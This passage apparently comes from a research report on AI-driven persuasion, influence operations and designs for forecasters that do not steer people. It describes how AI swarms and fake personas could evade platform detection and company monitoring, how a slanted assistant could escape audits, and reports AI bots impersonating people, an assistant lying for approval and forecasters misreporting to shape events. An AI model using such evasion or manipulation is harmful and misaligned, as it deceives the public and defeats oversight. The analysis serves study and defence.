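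The levers study went beyond demographics by giving models each person's starting opinion and their explanation of it. In one version, the model that chose between drafts also used this information, along with nine facts about demographics and politics, to predict which reply would move that person. No experiment here comes closer to searching for a persuasive reply with a model of the individual, but the gain was below one point.

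Experiments with digital twins by Peng and colleagues also suggest that knowing more about a person brings diminishing returns. Using hundreds of a person's answers instead of a few demographic facts raised the twins' correlation with real answers by only about a third. If the gain from personalisation rose in the same proportion, it would increase from 0.43 points to about 0.6. That is only a rough guide, since predicting someone's answers is different from predicting which argument will persuade them.

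*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used the most detailed profiles. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had a profile of each person based on a long survey of personality, life events and habits. A second group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, and a third group's kept no information between sessions. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but neither kind of personalisation increased this effect or made people more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

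On the first day, people in both personalised groups were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice, although the gap later narrowed. The chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember yet, so the cause may have been its instructions to personalise rather than any knowledge of the person. By the end, the group with the memory accepted more of the plausible suggestions in the over-reliance test, and their rate of revealing personal information had grown faster. Both of these later findings are exploratory, but the second could be useful to a manipulator, because each disclosure adds detail to the profile.

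These chatbots were meant to help and had no hidden goal, so the study can't show how persuasive a system with a hidden goal would be if it had a detailed profile of the person. None of these experiments gave a chatbot meant to persuade months of someone's private messages, or a record of which arguments had persuaded that person before. A company that runs a popular assistant could have both. The existing results make it less likely that such data would make a chatbot much more persuasive, but they don't rule it out.

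Facts about people may be more useful for choosing whom to contact than for wording the message. In the petition experiments, opinions changed mostly among people who did not support the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who did. A campaign that knows who supports its cause can send arguments to non-supporters and requests for signatures to supporters. The personalisation experiments would not measure this gain, because they assign people to conversations at random and vary only the information the chatbot has about them.

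## What would large-scale manipulation require, and has it happened?

To manipulate people on a large scale, an operator has to get the attention of millions, which is much harder than persuading them once they are listening. Covert campaigns already use AI, mostly to produce text faster and in better English, but the evidence on the best-known ones doesn't show that they changed many minds. A chatbot that people consult every day already has their attention, and outsiders would find its influence hard to detect.

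### From one conversation to an electorate

Researchers who study persuasion recruit people to sit through a conversation. A real campaign has to attract them first, and the number it persuades is a product of four factors:

people persuaded = people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a campaign advertises a chatbot to 10 million voters before a referendum. If 1% of them click and stay for ten minutes, the chatbot holds 100,000 conversations. If each conversation makes the person 10 percentage points more likely to back the campaign's side, the campaign gains 10,000 supporters. If 40% of the effect remains a month later, 4,000 of them are left, or 0.04% of the voters the campaign reached. The 1% is a guess, while the 10 points and the 40% are in line with experiments on single political issues.

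In this example, low engagement limits the total more than the other factors do. Only 1% of the voters start a conversation, so the share who engage could in principle rise a hundredfold. Holding every conversation just before the vote would avoid the loss over time and multiply the total by 2.5. A better chatbot might double it, since the largest effects that Chen and colleagues measured were about 20 points.

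*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates from simulations that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $74, including the cost of exposure, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those rates, $1 million would persuade about 13,500 to 20,800 voters instead of 10,000, a difference that could matter in a close race.

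If one conversation in ten succeeds, as in the example, those prices work out at $4.80 to $7.40 per conversation. The computing for ten minutes of chat probably costs a few cents, so almost all the money is spent on finding someone to talk to. If exposure were free and the computing cost 5 cents, persuading a voter would cost 50 cents. The paper concludes that the chatbots of 2025 probably did not pose a substantial threat to democracies, but that this could change if exposure became easier to scale.

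Campaigns run by humans have had the same difficulty. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

Some operators can do harm without persuading anybody. Ohlberg (2026) points out in *Outsourcing Influence* that even simple networks of fake accounts can silence people by flooding a discussion or mass-reporting their posts. The calculation above doesn't include this kind of harm.

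### Fake journalists and a fake think tank

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes two campaigns whose operators used ChatGPT. The Russian campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators ran a research centre whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for and wrote much of its output themselves (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators used ChatGPT to help create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

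KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators of one campaign said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, the story reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for Bandera's supporters.

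The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. They also posted AI-written comments on social media, which few people liked or answered. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI rated the articles at level 4 and the comments at level 2 on the Breakout Scale, which grades how far a campaign spreads. The same people used the same chatbot for both, so the articles probably spread further because the outlets already had readers.

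The Russian campaign was rated level 5, the second-highest level, because politicians in several countries responded to it. The rating doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, so their own claims of success deserve little trust.

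Neither group seems to have modelled how its targets would respond. In the published accounts, the operators used AI to write and polish text, pitch articles and report to their superiors. Nothing suggests that an AI system predicted that Bandera would anger people in Poland, though someone may have guessed it. OpenAI found that both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before the age of AI. AI did help the Iranians, whose articles were fluent enough to get past editors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago.

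### GoLaxy's profiles

In April 2025, Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University received a link to 399 pages of documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that the documents describe how the company would collect millions of social network posts, build psychological profiles from them, and have a language model run fake personas tailored to individual targets. In an essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and a colleague write that the system adapted its content to a person's values, beliefs, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities. GoLaxy denied that it had built a bot network or tools for profiling individuals.

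These plans come much closer to modelling the target than anything in the Russian or Iranian campaigns. But a profile, like a digital twin, can describe a person without showing how much a given message would influence them. GoLaxy claims in its documents that the personas adapt in real time, but the published accounts don't explain how the company would find out which adaptations worked.

GoLaxy's known results are modest. According to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), the company used fake Facebook accounts during the pandemic to spread Elon Musk's praise for China's policies, without much apparent effect. Before Taiwan's 2024 election, it recommended messages that would exploit divisions among the Taiwanese, and experts disagree about whether this worked. The documents do not show that its automated system generated and distributed targeted propaganda.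 According to the documents, GoLaxy had profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress, but American officials saw no evidence of a GoLaxy campaign in the United States. Most of the dated documents come from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so some of this work predates capable chatbots.

Ohlberg reports that the fake accounts in the files are at an early stage of development and that fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing. GoLaxy had trouble creating personas on Facebook and was short of money. To avoid detection on Western platforms, each persona posts from a single device with a stable internet address and keeps to one time zone, which makes it expensive to run a large number of them.

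### Bots on a debating forum

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change or significantly challenge their view. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there for about four months, and their experiment became public in April 2025. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments.

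The forum's members had asked to hear counterarguments, so the researchers did not face the shortage of willing listeners that limits political campaigns. The number of deltas is also weak evidence of what AI added, because human commenters making the same points might have earned some of them.

Some of the bots' methods were plainly manipulative. They posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. A reader who gives a comment extra weight because a trauma counsellor seems to have written it is relying on false evidence, even if the argument is good. Dataconomy (2025) reports that no forum member flagged the accounts during the experiment. The university stood by its approval of the study but warned the principal investigator,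 according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

The Zurich team modeled its targets, at least crudely. For some comments, a separate language model first inferred the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. Like GoLaxy's profiles, these details described the person without showing what would change their mind.

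### Could a swarm learn what works?

Schroeder and colleagues argue in *Science* that the next generation of campaigns will learn from people's reactions. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep persistent identities, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to responses as they come in, need little human oversight and work across platforms. One operator might run thousands of agents, which would map a social network, join its communities, try out different messages and copy whatever got the best response.

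Such a swarm would learn by trial and error, so it would not need a causal model of anyone or have to predict how thousands of people interact, which current models do badly. It might not even need long conversations, because many seemingly independent voices that agree can make an opinion look like the majority view. People respond to apparent majorities, as they did in the experiment that Proma and colleagues repeated.

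A swarm needs an audience to learn which messages work, as well as to persuade people. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms might run millions of small tests comparing versions of a message. Telling a 10% response rate from an 11% one takes 15,000 people per version, so a million such tests of two versions each would need 30 billion views. Telling 10% from 20% takes only about 200 people per version. A swarm could therefore discard its worst messages quickly, but refining the good ones would take a very large audience.

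The tests would also be harder to interpret than a company's experiments on its own users. A platform's ranking algorithm decides who sees each post, so two versions may reach different kinds of people, and people who have seen one version talk to people who have seen the other. In the terms of the peacekeeper example, the first problem is confounding and the second is interference. A swarm can most easily count likes and replies, which may be poor measures of belief.

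Sceptics have made the point about attention for years. OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operators produce more text and translate it better, but didn't solve their main problem, distribution. The October 2026 cases support this. Rival campaigns are another obstacle, since two equally skilled swarms on opposite sides would cancel out much of each other's effect on opinion. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that the contest would be equal, because honest campaigners can't impersonate people or exploit their fears, and outrage tends to spread further than civil argument.

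People also discount sources they distrust, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found when they warned participants that a chatbot was biased. But this protects people only when they know who is speaking, and nobody on the Reddit forum knew. Suspecting everyone isn't a good substitute, because real people then get accused of being bots. Some operators may even want to be exposed because of the confusion it causes.

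The sceptics' case is convincing for the campaigns documented so far. But it rests mainly on how hard it is to get people's attention, and a popular product already has their attention.

### An assistant that people already use

If half of the 10 million voters in the earlier example used the same AI assistant, and a fifth of those users asked it something relevant to the referendum, it would have 1 million relevant conversations without any advertising. A slant that moved one person in 100 would gain 10,000 supporters, as many as the advertised chatbot gained by moving one in 10. If the slant also moved one in 10, it would gain 100,000 supporters, or 1% of the electorate.

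The assistant would have other advantages. It may have months of a user's messages, and it can return to a subject before the effect of the last conversation has worn off. Users also come to it for help, so they may be less on guard than with a stranger on a forum.

The company that runs the assistant could introduce a slant, on its own initiative or under pressure from a government. A business that builds a service on someone else's model could do the same, like the airline whose assistant promoted vouchers in the tests by Jiang and colleagues. Training on users' approval could also produce a slant that nobody chose. In the first two cases, the company responsible would risk losing customers if an employee disclosed the slant.

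Outsiders could try to influence the assistant through what it reads. Schroeder and colleagues describe "LLM grooming", the practice of filling the web with propaganda so that language models are trained on it. They point to a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which has duplicated articles across hundreds of web domains. The sites are awkward to use and few people visit them, so the articles are probably meant to be picked up by programs that collect text for AI companies. This is reasonable evidence of an attempt, but it doesn't show how often assistants repeat the network's claims or how many users believe them. An outsider who plants text also has little control over how it affects a model.

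The evidence for the rest of this route comes from experiments such as those by Shen and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, who gave test assistants hidden goals. We can't tell from either study whether any widely used product is steering its users' politics.

### What monitoring could miss

An AI company can monitor only its own models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that more and more of the operators OpenAI caught appeared to use several companies' models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) makes the same point about a Chinese influence operator, whose colleagues also ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers, where no AI company can see the prompts.

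The known cases may also be the ones where the operators were careless. The Russian operators wrote their internal reports with ChatGPT, and Linvill thinks this shortcut helped get them caught. If a more disciplined group had used an open model for the same work, OpenAI would have had nothing to find.

To find manipulation, social networks mostly look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike. Agents that vary their wording and posting times could escape detection, and GoLaxy designed its personas' habits with this in mind. Governments may also notice less of it than they used to. The New York Times reports that the Trump administration dismantled the teams at the State Department, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that warned the public about foreign campaigns.

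A slanted assistant would be even harder to catch, because it needs no fake accounts. An auditor who opens a new account sees only what the assistant tells new users, which may differ from what it tells someone whose messages it has stored for a year. Opinion polls wouldn't reveal the effect either. Reliably detecting a shift of one percentage point between two polls takes about 39,000 respondents in each, and a shift could have many causes besides the assistant. The company could measure the effect by giving a random group of users a different version, but outsiders would need its cooperation to run that experiment.

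## Can a forecaster inform people without steering them?

If outsiders can't reliably tell when an assistant slants its answers, it would help to build systems with no incentive to slant them. Rewarding a forecaster only for accuracy is not always enough, because once people act on its forecasts, it can sometimes score better by misreporting and so influencing what happens. Researchers have proposed several designs to remove this incentive, mostly on paper or in small simulations. None of them stops the person who runs the forecaster from asking it which message would best sway people.

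### When the forecast changes the event

A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the chance of the event it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues named the problem in machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), it arises whenever a prediction concerns people. Sometimes the forecast is meant to change the outcome, as when a warning helps a patient avoid a disease.

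Suppose a popular website forecasts whether a town's petrol stations will run dry this week. Drivers who expect a shortage fill their tanks, so if the site announces a probability p, the true chance becomes

q = 0.2 + 0.6p.

Only one forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it is still right after people have read it. Setting q equal to p gives p = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

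q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − 2p) + p² = 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p).

| Announced chance | True chance afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The self-consistent forecast gets the worst score. A system that only maximizes its score will announce 0% or 100%, because either forecast makes the outcome easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the penalty for misreporting.

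Such a system is indifferent to whether a shortage happens, unlike a forecaster with money on the outcome. If a forecaster holds contracts that pay $1 in a shortage, announcing 100% instead of 50% raises the value of each from 50 to 80 cents, so it has an incentive to announce 100%. FutureSearch already bets on its own system's forecasts, which creates no such incentive as long as the forecasts don't affect the events.

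The influence in this example is strong, since each point added to the forecast adds 0.6 points to the true chance. If each point added less than half a point, and 50% were still the self-consistent forecast, 50% would also be the best-scoring announcement. But that is a special case. If the true chance is 0.24 + 0.2p, where p is the announced forecast, the self-consistent forecast is 30% and the best-scoring announcement is about 23%, which makes the true chance about 29%. Unless the best-scoring announcement is 0% or 100%, it differs from the true chance by the strength of the influence times the announcement's distance from 50%. Here that is 0.2 × 27 points, or about 5 points.

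A different scoring rule would not solve the problem. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who cannot influence the event does best on average by stating its real belief. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) proves that under every strictly proper rule, there are some cases where only one forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it matches the true probabilities after people respond to it, but a different forecast scores best. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people respond, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In 948 randomly generated worlds with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

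If Oesterheld and colleagues know a limit on the forecaster's influence, they can design a scoring rule for yes-or-no questions that brings the best-scoring forecast as close as they like to a self-consistent one. But the stakes become extremely uneven, like paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy at probabilities near two thirds and a few cents at probabilities near one half. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can get arbitrarily close. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but only in a particular model of yes-or-no questions that includes audits.

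Even an honest forecast can bring about a bad outcome. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, meaning that publishing any one of them makes a run exactly that likely. Under their formula, a system designed only to minimize its Brier score would announce that a run is certain. That makes a run about 95% likely and gives the system a score of 0.054, which is better than the 0.09 it would get for an honest 10% or 90% because lower scores are better.

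Developers could instead have the system repeatedly adjust its forecast to match what happened after the last one, without rewarding it for changing the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that procedures like this can lead to self-consistent forecasts. In the bank example, though, the forecast would settle at 10% if it started below 60% and at 90% if it started above, so the bank's survival would depend on the starting forecast.

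A system that settled at 90% would have an excellent record, because runs would follow 90% of its warnings. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape events while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. A good track record is therefore no evidence that a forecaster did not influence events.

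### Forecasting each option separately

A forecast can make itself wrong by changing what people do. For example, a forecast of many Covid cases may lead a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a simplified version in which the government acts only if the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%, and its measures always work, so no single forecast can be right.

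The remedy is to forecast each option separately, for example many cases if the government does nothing and few if it acts. Both forecasts stay true whoever reads them, provided that they affect cases only through the government's decision and nothing else confounds the link between that decision and the number of cases. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, does something similar when it projects temperatures under different pollution scenarios.

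These forecasts are harder to score because only the chosen option is tested. Suppose policy A would succeed 60% of the time and policy B 10% of the time, and a minister picks whichever has the better forecast. A forecaster who reports these odds honestly gets A chosen and expects a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. By claiming that A has only a 5% chance, the forecaster can get B chosen instead and expect a score of 0.09, and nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false because A is never tried.

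Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules fail in general here, and they propose two alternatives. One is to score the forecaster with an unbiased estimate of the gap between its forecast and the true probabilities. The other is to tie its reward to how well the decision turns out for the decision-maker, so that getting B chosen lowers its reward. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a third, in which the decision-maker keeps the forecaster honest by sometimes choosing at random, but few ministers would adopt a policy they expect to fail for that purpose.

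Tying the forecaster's reward to the decision-maker's success gives it an incentive to advance that person's goals, whether they are good or bad. It would be rewarded when a minister's policy worked, but also when a propagandist's propaganda did.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

Another approach is to reward only forecasts that cannot influence anybody. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call their version a counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. After each answer, a random draw decides whether people will see it. Usually they will, and the oracle shuts down without a reward before they read it. Occasionally the answer stays hidden, and an automatic program scores the forecast after the event. Since only hidden answers earn a reward, the oracle does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its forecast.

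The main objection is that people do read most of the forecasts, and those can be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When the public saw a forecast, the company earned 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would normally earn 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and the company then earned 7.8.

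This error may not be a fault. The only forecast that would have been right after publication is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but it would have been right only because publishing it raised the profit by three quarters. A forecast of 6 describes the company before the forecaster's influence, and a reader who knows this can adjust for that influence. If a bank is sound unless people panic, a regulator would probably want the published forecast to be the one that assumes nobody reads it.

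In the hidden rounds, people also have to act without seeing the forecast. To learn whether a treatment works, for example, doctors must sometimes give it to patients without that information. If people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, the first will learn to forecast what happens when people react to the second oracle's answer. This is a serious problem when many companies publish forecasts about the same events, because they would all have to hide their answers at the same time.

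In an online discussion, *problems with counterfactual oracles*, critics add that a very capable system might tamper with the scoring program, that it must care only about the current question, and that it would learn slowly if few answers were hidden. Defenders reply that developers could train it on ordinary data first and use the hidden rounds to keep it up to date. An oracle that cares only about the current question can still learn probabilities, because it has to state them in its forecasts. Other agents with one-step goals may learn which action works best without learning how often it works.

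Developers can get much of the same protection by training on past events, such as last year's election, because the system's answers can't affect their outcomes. Many already do this for forecasting, but the system then learns nothing from what happens after its release.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe, so it could not write an elaborate manipulative argument. But a single "yes" could still start a bank run, and Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking questions where giving an answer makes it likely to come true.

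### Predictors without goals

In 2025, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed the "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this as a bet on architecture: as systems become more capable, developers would channel the growth into theories and calibrated predictions instead of open-ended action. LawZero, the non-profit developing the idea, published a formal case for its safety in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a pipeline with three stages:

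1. A program rewrites the training text as records of who said what. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's claim that its product is safe becomes evidence that the company made the claim on a certain date. Only measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. The aim is for the system to explain why people say things, including lies and sales talk, instead of learning to talk like them.
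2. A "Predictor" learns from this fixed set of records to give the probability of any statement about the world. Developers never reward or select a version of it because of what its forecasts would cause. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training.
3. Ordinary software decides what to release. It withholds a forecast if the Predictor estimates that publishing it would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount.

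The Predictor treats publishing its own forecast as an intervention, so it can estimate how likely a bank run would be if it announced a 10% chance of one. The software can then search for self-consistent forecasts, meaning those that remain accurate after publication. If there are several, it picks one by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast that leads to the least harm.

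In the bank example, it would presumably announce 10%, which is sensible but still steers people. The design moves the choice from the training process, where nobody can see it, to a rule that people can read and argue about. Somebody still has to write that rule, and agreeing on one will be harder when the competing forecasts favour different political parties.

The safety argument rests on a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

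P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

All possible Predictors can be sorted into groups by how far they are from the ideal forecaster. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors, and that C is modest because nothing in training rewards those errors.

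Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users over 100 critical replies each, the Predictor would have to pass 10,000 replies that it should have blocked. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small because it does assume independence, and a neural network's mistakes are often related. A Predictor that underrates emotional dependence in one conversation will probably underrate it in thousands of others, so this one flaw could cause most of the 10,000 mistakes.

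Nobody can calculate C or R directly, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Their paper sets out requirements but gives no finished method for rewriting the data, and it reports no experiments. The design also calls for training the Predictor from scratch rather than from an existing language model, so a full test will be expensive. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale. The argument that consequence-invariant training removes a direct incentive to steer seems sound. It is unknown whether the resulting system would forecast as well as the language models that now match superforecasters.

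### Leaving beliefs out of the objective

A system that has to act, such as a video recommender, needs an objective. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes giving it no credit for results achieved by changing people. The paper calls part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate influence, as a user's preferences and political beliefs are. A path-specific objective counts only those effects of an action on the reward that do not pass through anything delicate.

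Suppose an angry video gets 4 views today and changes a user's tastes so that there are 10 views next week. A cooking video gets 6 views today and doesn't change the user's tastes, so there are 5 views next week. An ordinary recommender compares the totals, 14 and 11, and shows the angry video. A path-specific recommender calculates next week's views as if the user's tastes had not changed, so it compares 4 + 5 = 9 with 6 + 5 = 11 and shows the cooking video.

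Farquhar and colleagues first tried this in a toy world where a person blocks the short path to an ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and gets a reward of 10. The path-specific agent takes the long way round and gets 1. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path, because it can respond to the person's position but gains nothing by changing it.

Farquhar and colleagues then simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The path-specific version changed users' preferences less and was about as accurate. But preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users grew to like whatever they saw. Removing the incentive to change people does not prevent a system from changing them as a side effect, so the method keeps people safe only if such accidental influence is mostly harmless. Farquhar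 and colleagues suggest that this may be true of political beliefs, which already withstand influence from many directions. But they also describe a user for whom the most interesting content happens to be radicalising.

Another difficulty is working out what the person's tastes would have been otherwise. Experiments cannot identify this beyond a single step without further assumptions. Developers can assume that tastes stay as they were, as in the example above, or simulate how tastes would develop under a harmless policy. The second option was slightly better in the recommender test, but with real users it would require a good causal model of how people change, which is also what a manipulator would want.

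The method fits an adviser less well than a recommender. A doctor's explanation helps because the patient comes to believe it, so an objective that ignores every effect on beliefs doesn't reward explaining. Developers would want to exclude manipulation without excluding information, but a causal graph doesn't separate the two. It represents the effects of a true statistic and a frightening lie with the same arrow from message to belief.

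Informing people is easier to separate from steering them when the facts can be checked. The booking assistant learned to lie to win users' approval, but developers could have scored it as if users already knew that the booking had failed.

### Publishing the causal model

Forecasters could also publish the causal model behind a forecast so that outsiders can dispute individual parts of it. In the invented peacekeeping example, an officer who knew that the government had picked towns by lottery could challenge a published arrow from risk to deployment. The forecaster could attach a testable claim to each arrow, such as a prediction of how many towns new armed groups will appear in within a month of the troops' arrival. Critics could then find out which part of the model was wrong without waiting for the outcome of the final forecast.

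Disclosing a forecast's assumptions about how people will react to it would make one-sided influence easier to spot, though the forecast would still influence people. If a bank-run forecast depended on an assumption about how depositors would react to it, readers could see that assumption and ask why the forecaster had chosen 90% over 10%.

The published model may not be what produced the forecast, just as a language model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Bengio and colleagues partly address this by having their system base some forecasts on explicit statements, each with its own probability, which it can release with the answer. Outsiders could test any published model by changing an assumption and checking whether the system's forecast changes accordingly. This would take time and expertise, and most outsiders could not do it for a model with thousands of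 causal links.

Publishing a model also makes it available to people who want to misuse it. This risk seems acceptable for a model of an epidemic or a peacekeeping mission, which many people can improve and few can exploit. More people could probably exploit a model of which voters respond to fear than improve it, so the risk there seems too high.

### The operator still has goals

Suppose one of these designs works perfectly and produces a forecaster with no goal of influencing anyone. A campaign manager can still supply that goal and do the search, by asking the forecaster how well each of ten draft messages would work and sending the best one.

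A more honest and accurate forecaster makes this problem worse, because it helps the manager pick a more effective message. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude people's misuse of an honest Predictor from their scope. A path-specific objective doesn't help either if the operator writes it.

The designs still address manipulation that nobody ordered, such as a forecaster that learns to cause bank runs because runs are easy to predict. The part of LawZero's design that applies when someone does order manipulation is the software that withholds forecasts. An operator who runs that software can switch it off or define harm to suit themselves, so it protects the public only if someone else controls it.

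Even then, the harm from each answer may be too small to block. Suppose a harm starts out 1% likely and the software withholds any answer that would raise its odds by 10% or more. A hundred answers that each raise the odds by 5% would all get through, and if their effects compound, the harm becomes 57% likely. Bengio and colleagues suggest addressing this problem with a running budget for risk across many answers.

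### Which questions should a forecaster refuse?

Under the broadest restriction, a forecaster would answer questions about what will happen but not about what an action would change. This would block much of the most valuable work. A government could not ask how peacekeepers would affect violence, nor could a hospital ask how a new discharge rule would affect readmissions.

It would also be easy to evade. A campaign could ask, "If a firm sends this message to a random half of 10,000 voters in May, how much higher will support be in that half in June?" The answer is the message's treatment effect, though the question looks like an ordinary forecast of a future event. Vivalt's questions about economics trials had much the same form.

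Under a narrower rule, the forecaster would refuse only questions about how messages affect people's beliefs or behaviour. It could still answer questions about peacekeepers and discharge rules, but it could no longer help the health service that wants to help smokers quit. It also couldn't help a moderator find and remove the most damaging anti-vaccination posts, because the moderator needs the same ranking of posts as a propagandist.

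A forecaster would lose less of its usefulness by refusing questions about named individuals or very small groups. Personal details added little to persuasion in the largest experiment, so this rule would hardly weaken a mass campaign. It would mainly hinder fraudsters and others who look for the few people most likely to give in. It would also hinder services that tailor help to one person, but they could ask for that person's consent, which would be harder for a fraudster to do.

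Limiting the number of questions gives only partial protection against manipulation. In the earlier example, cutting the number of messages from 1,000 to 10 only halved the real gain from choosing the best one, because most of the gain comes from the first few comparisons. A limit strict enough to make a large difference would also stop a researcher from testing a long list of health messages.

The remaining option is a filter that tries to recognise bad intentions. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) presents theorems showing that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful model, and it applies them to the use of the Scientist AI as a guardrail. A filter can still stop careless users, but it has very little to detect when a campaign manager asks about "reader engagement".

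Checking who is asking looks more promising than judging each question by its wording. A provider could forecast the effects of policies for anyone, but rank persuasive messages only for identified users who state a purpose and agree to have their queries recorded. Health services and researchers could accept these conditions, but small charities and independent critics would find them a burden. This approach would depend on the provider's honesty, and it would not restrict people who run open models on their own computers or platforms that can test messages directly on their users.

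## What do laws, company policies and protections for users cover?

Most current rules on AI manipulation apply to harmful results, particular uses or very capable models. A service that only predicts how people would respond to a message falls largely outside them. The European Union has the broadest ban, but it covers only manipulation that causes significant harm or is likely to. Users also have few proven protections. Labels that identify a speaker as an AI seem to offer little protection, and a short lesson that made people harder to persuade may also have made them less open to good causes.

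### Manipulation under the EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans manipulation when all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
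4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition contains a counterfactual, which nobody can observe. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* therefore use a test from consumer law. Authorities need only show that the technique was likely to change the decision of an average member of the affected group. When the manipulation is highly personalised, they can consider its likely effect on a specific person instead.

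The ban applies even if no one intended the manipulation. The guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or by gaming human feedback. Williams and colleagues saw the second happen when they trained a model on simulated users' approval. A provider has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

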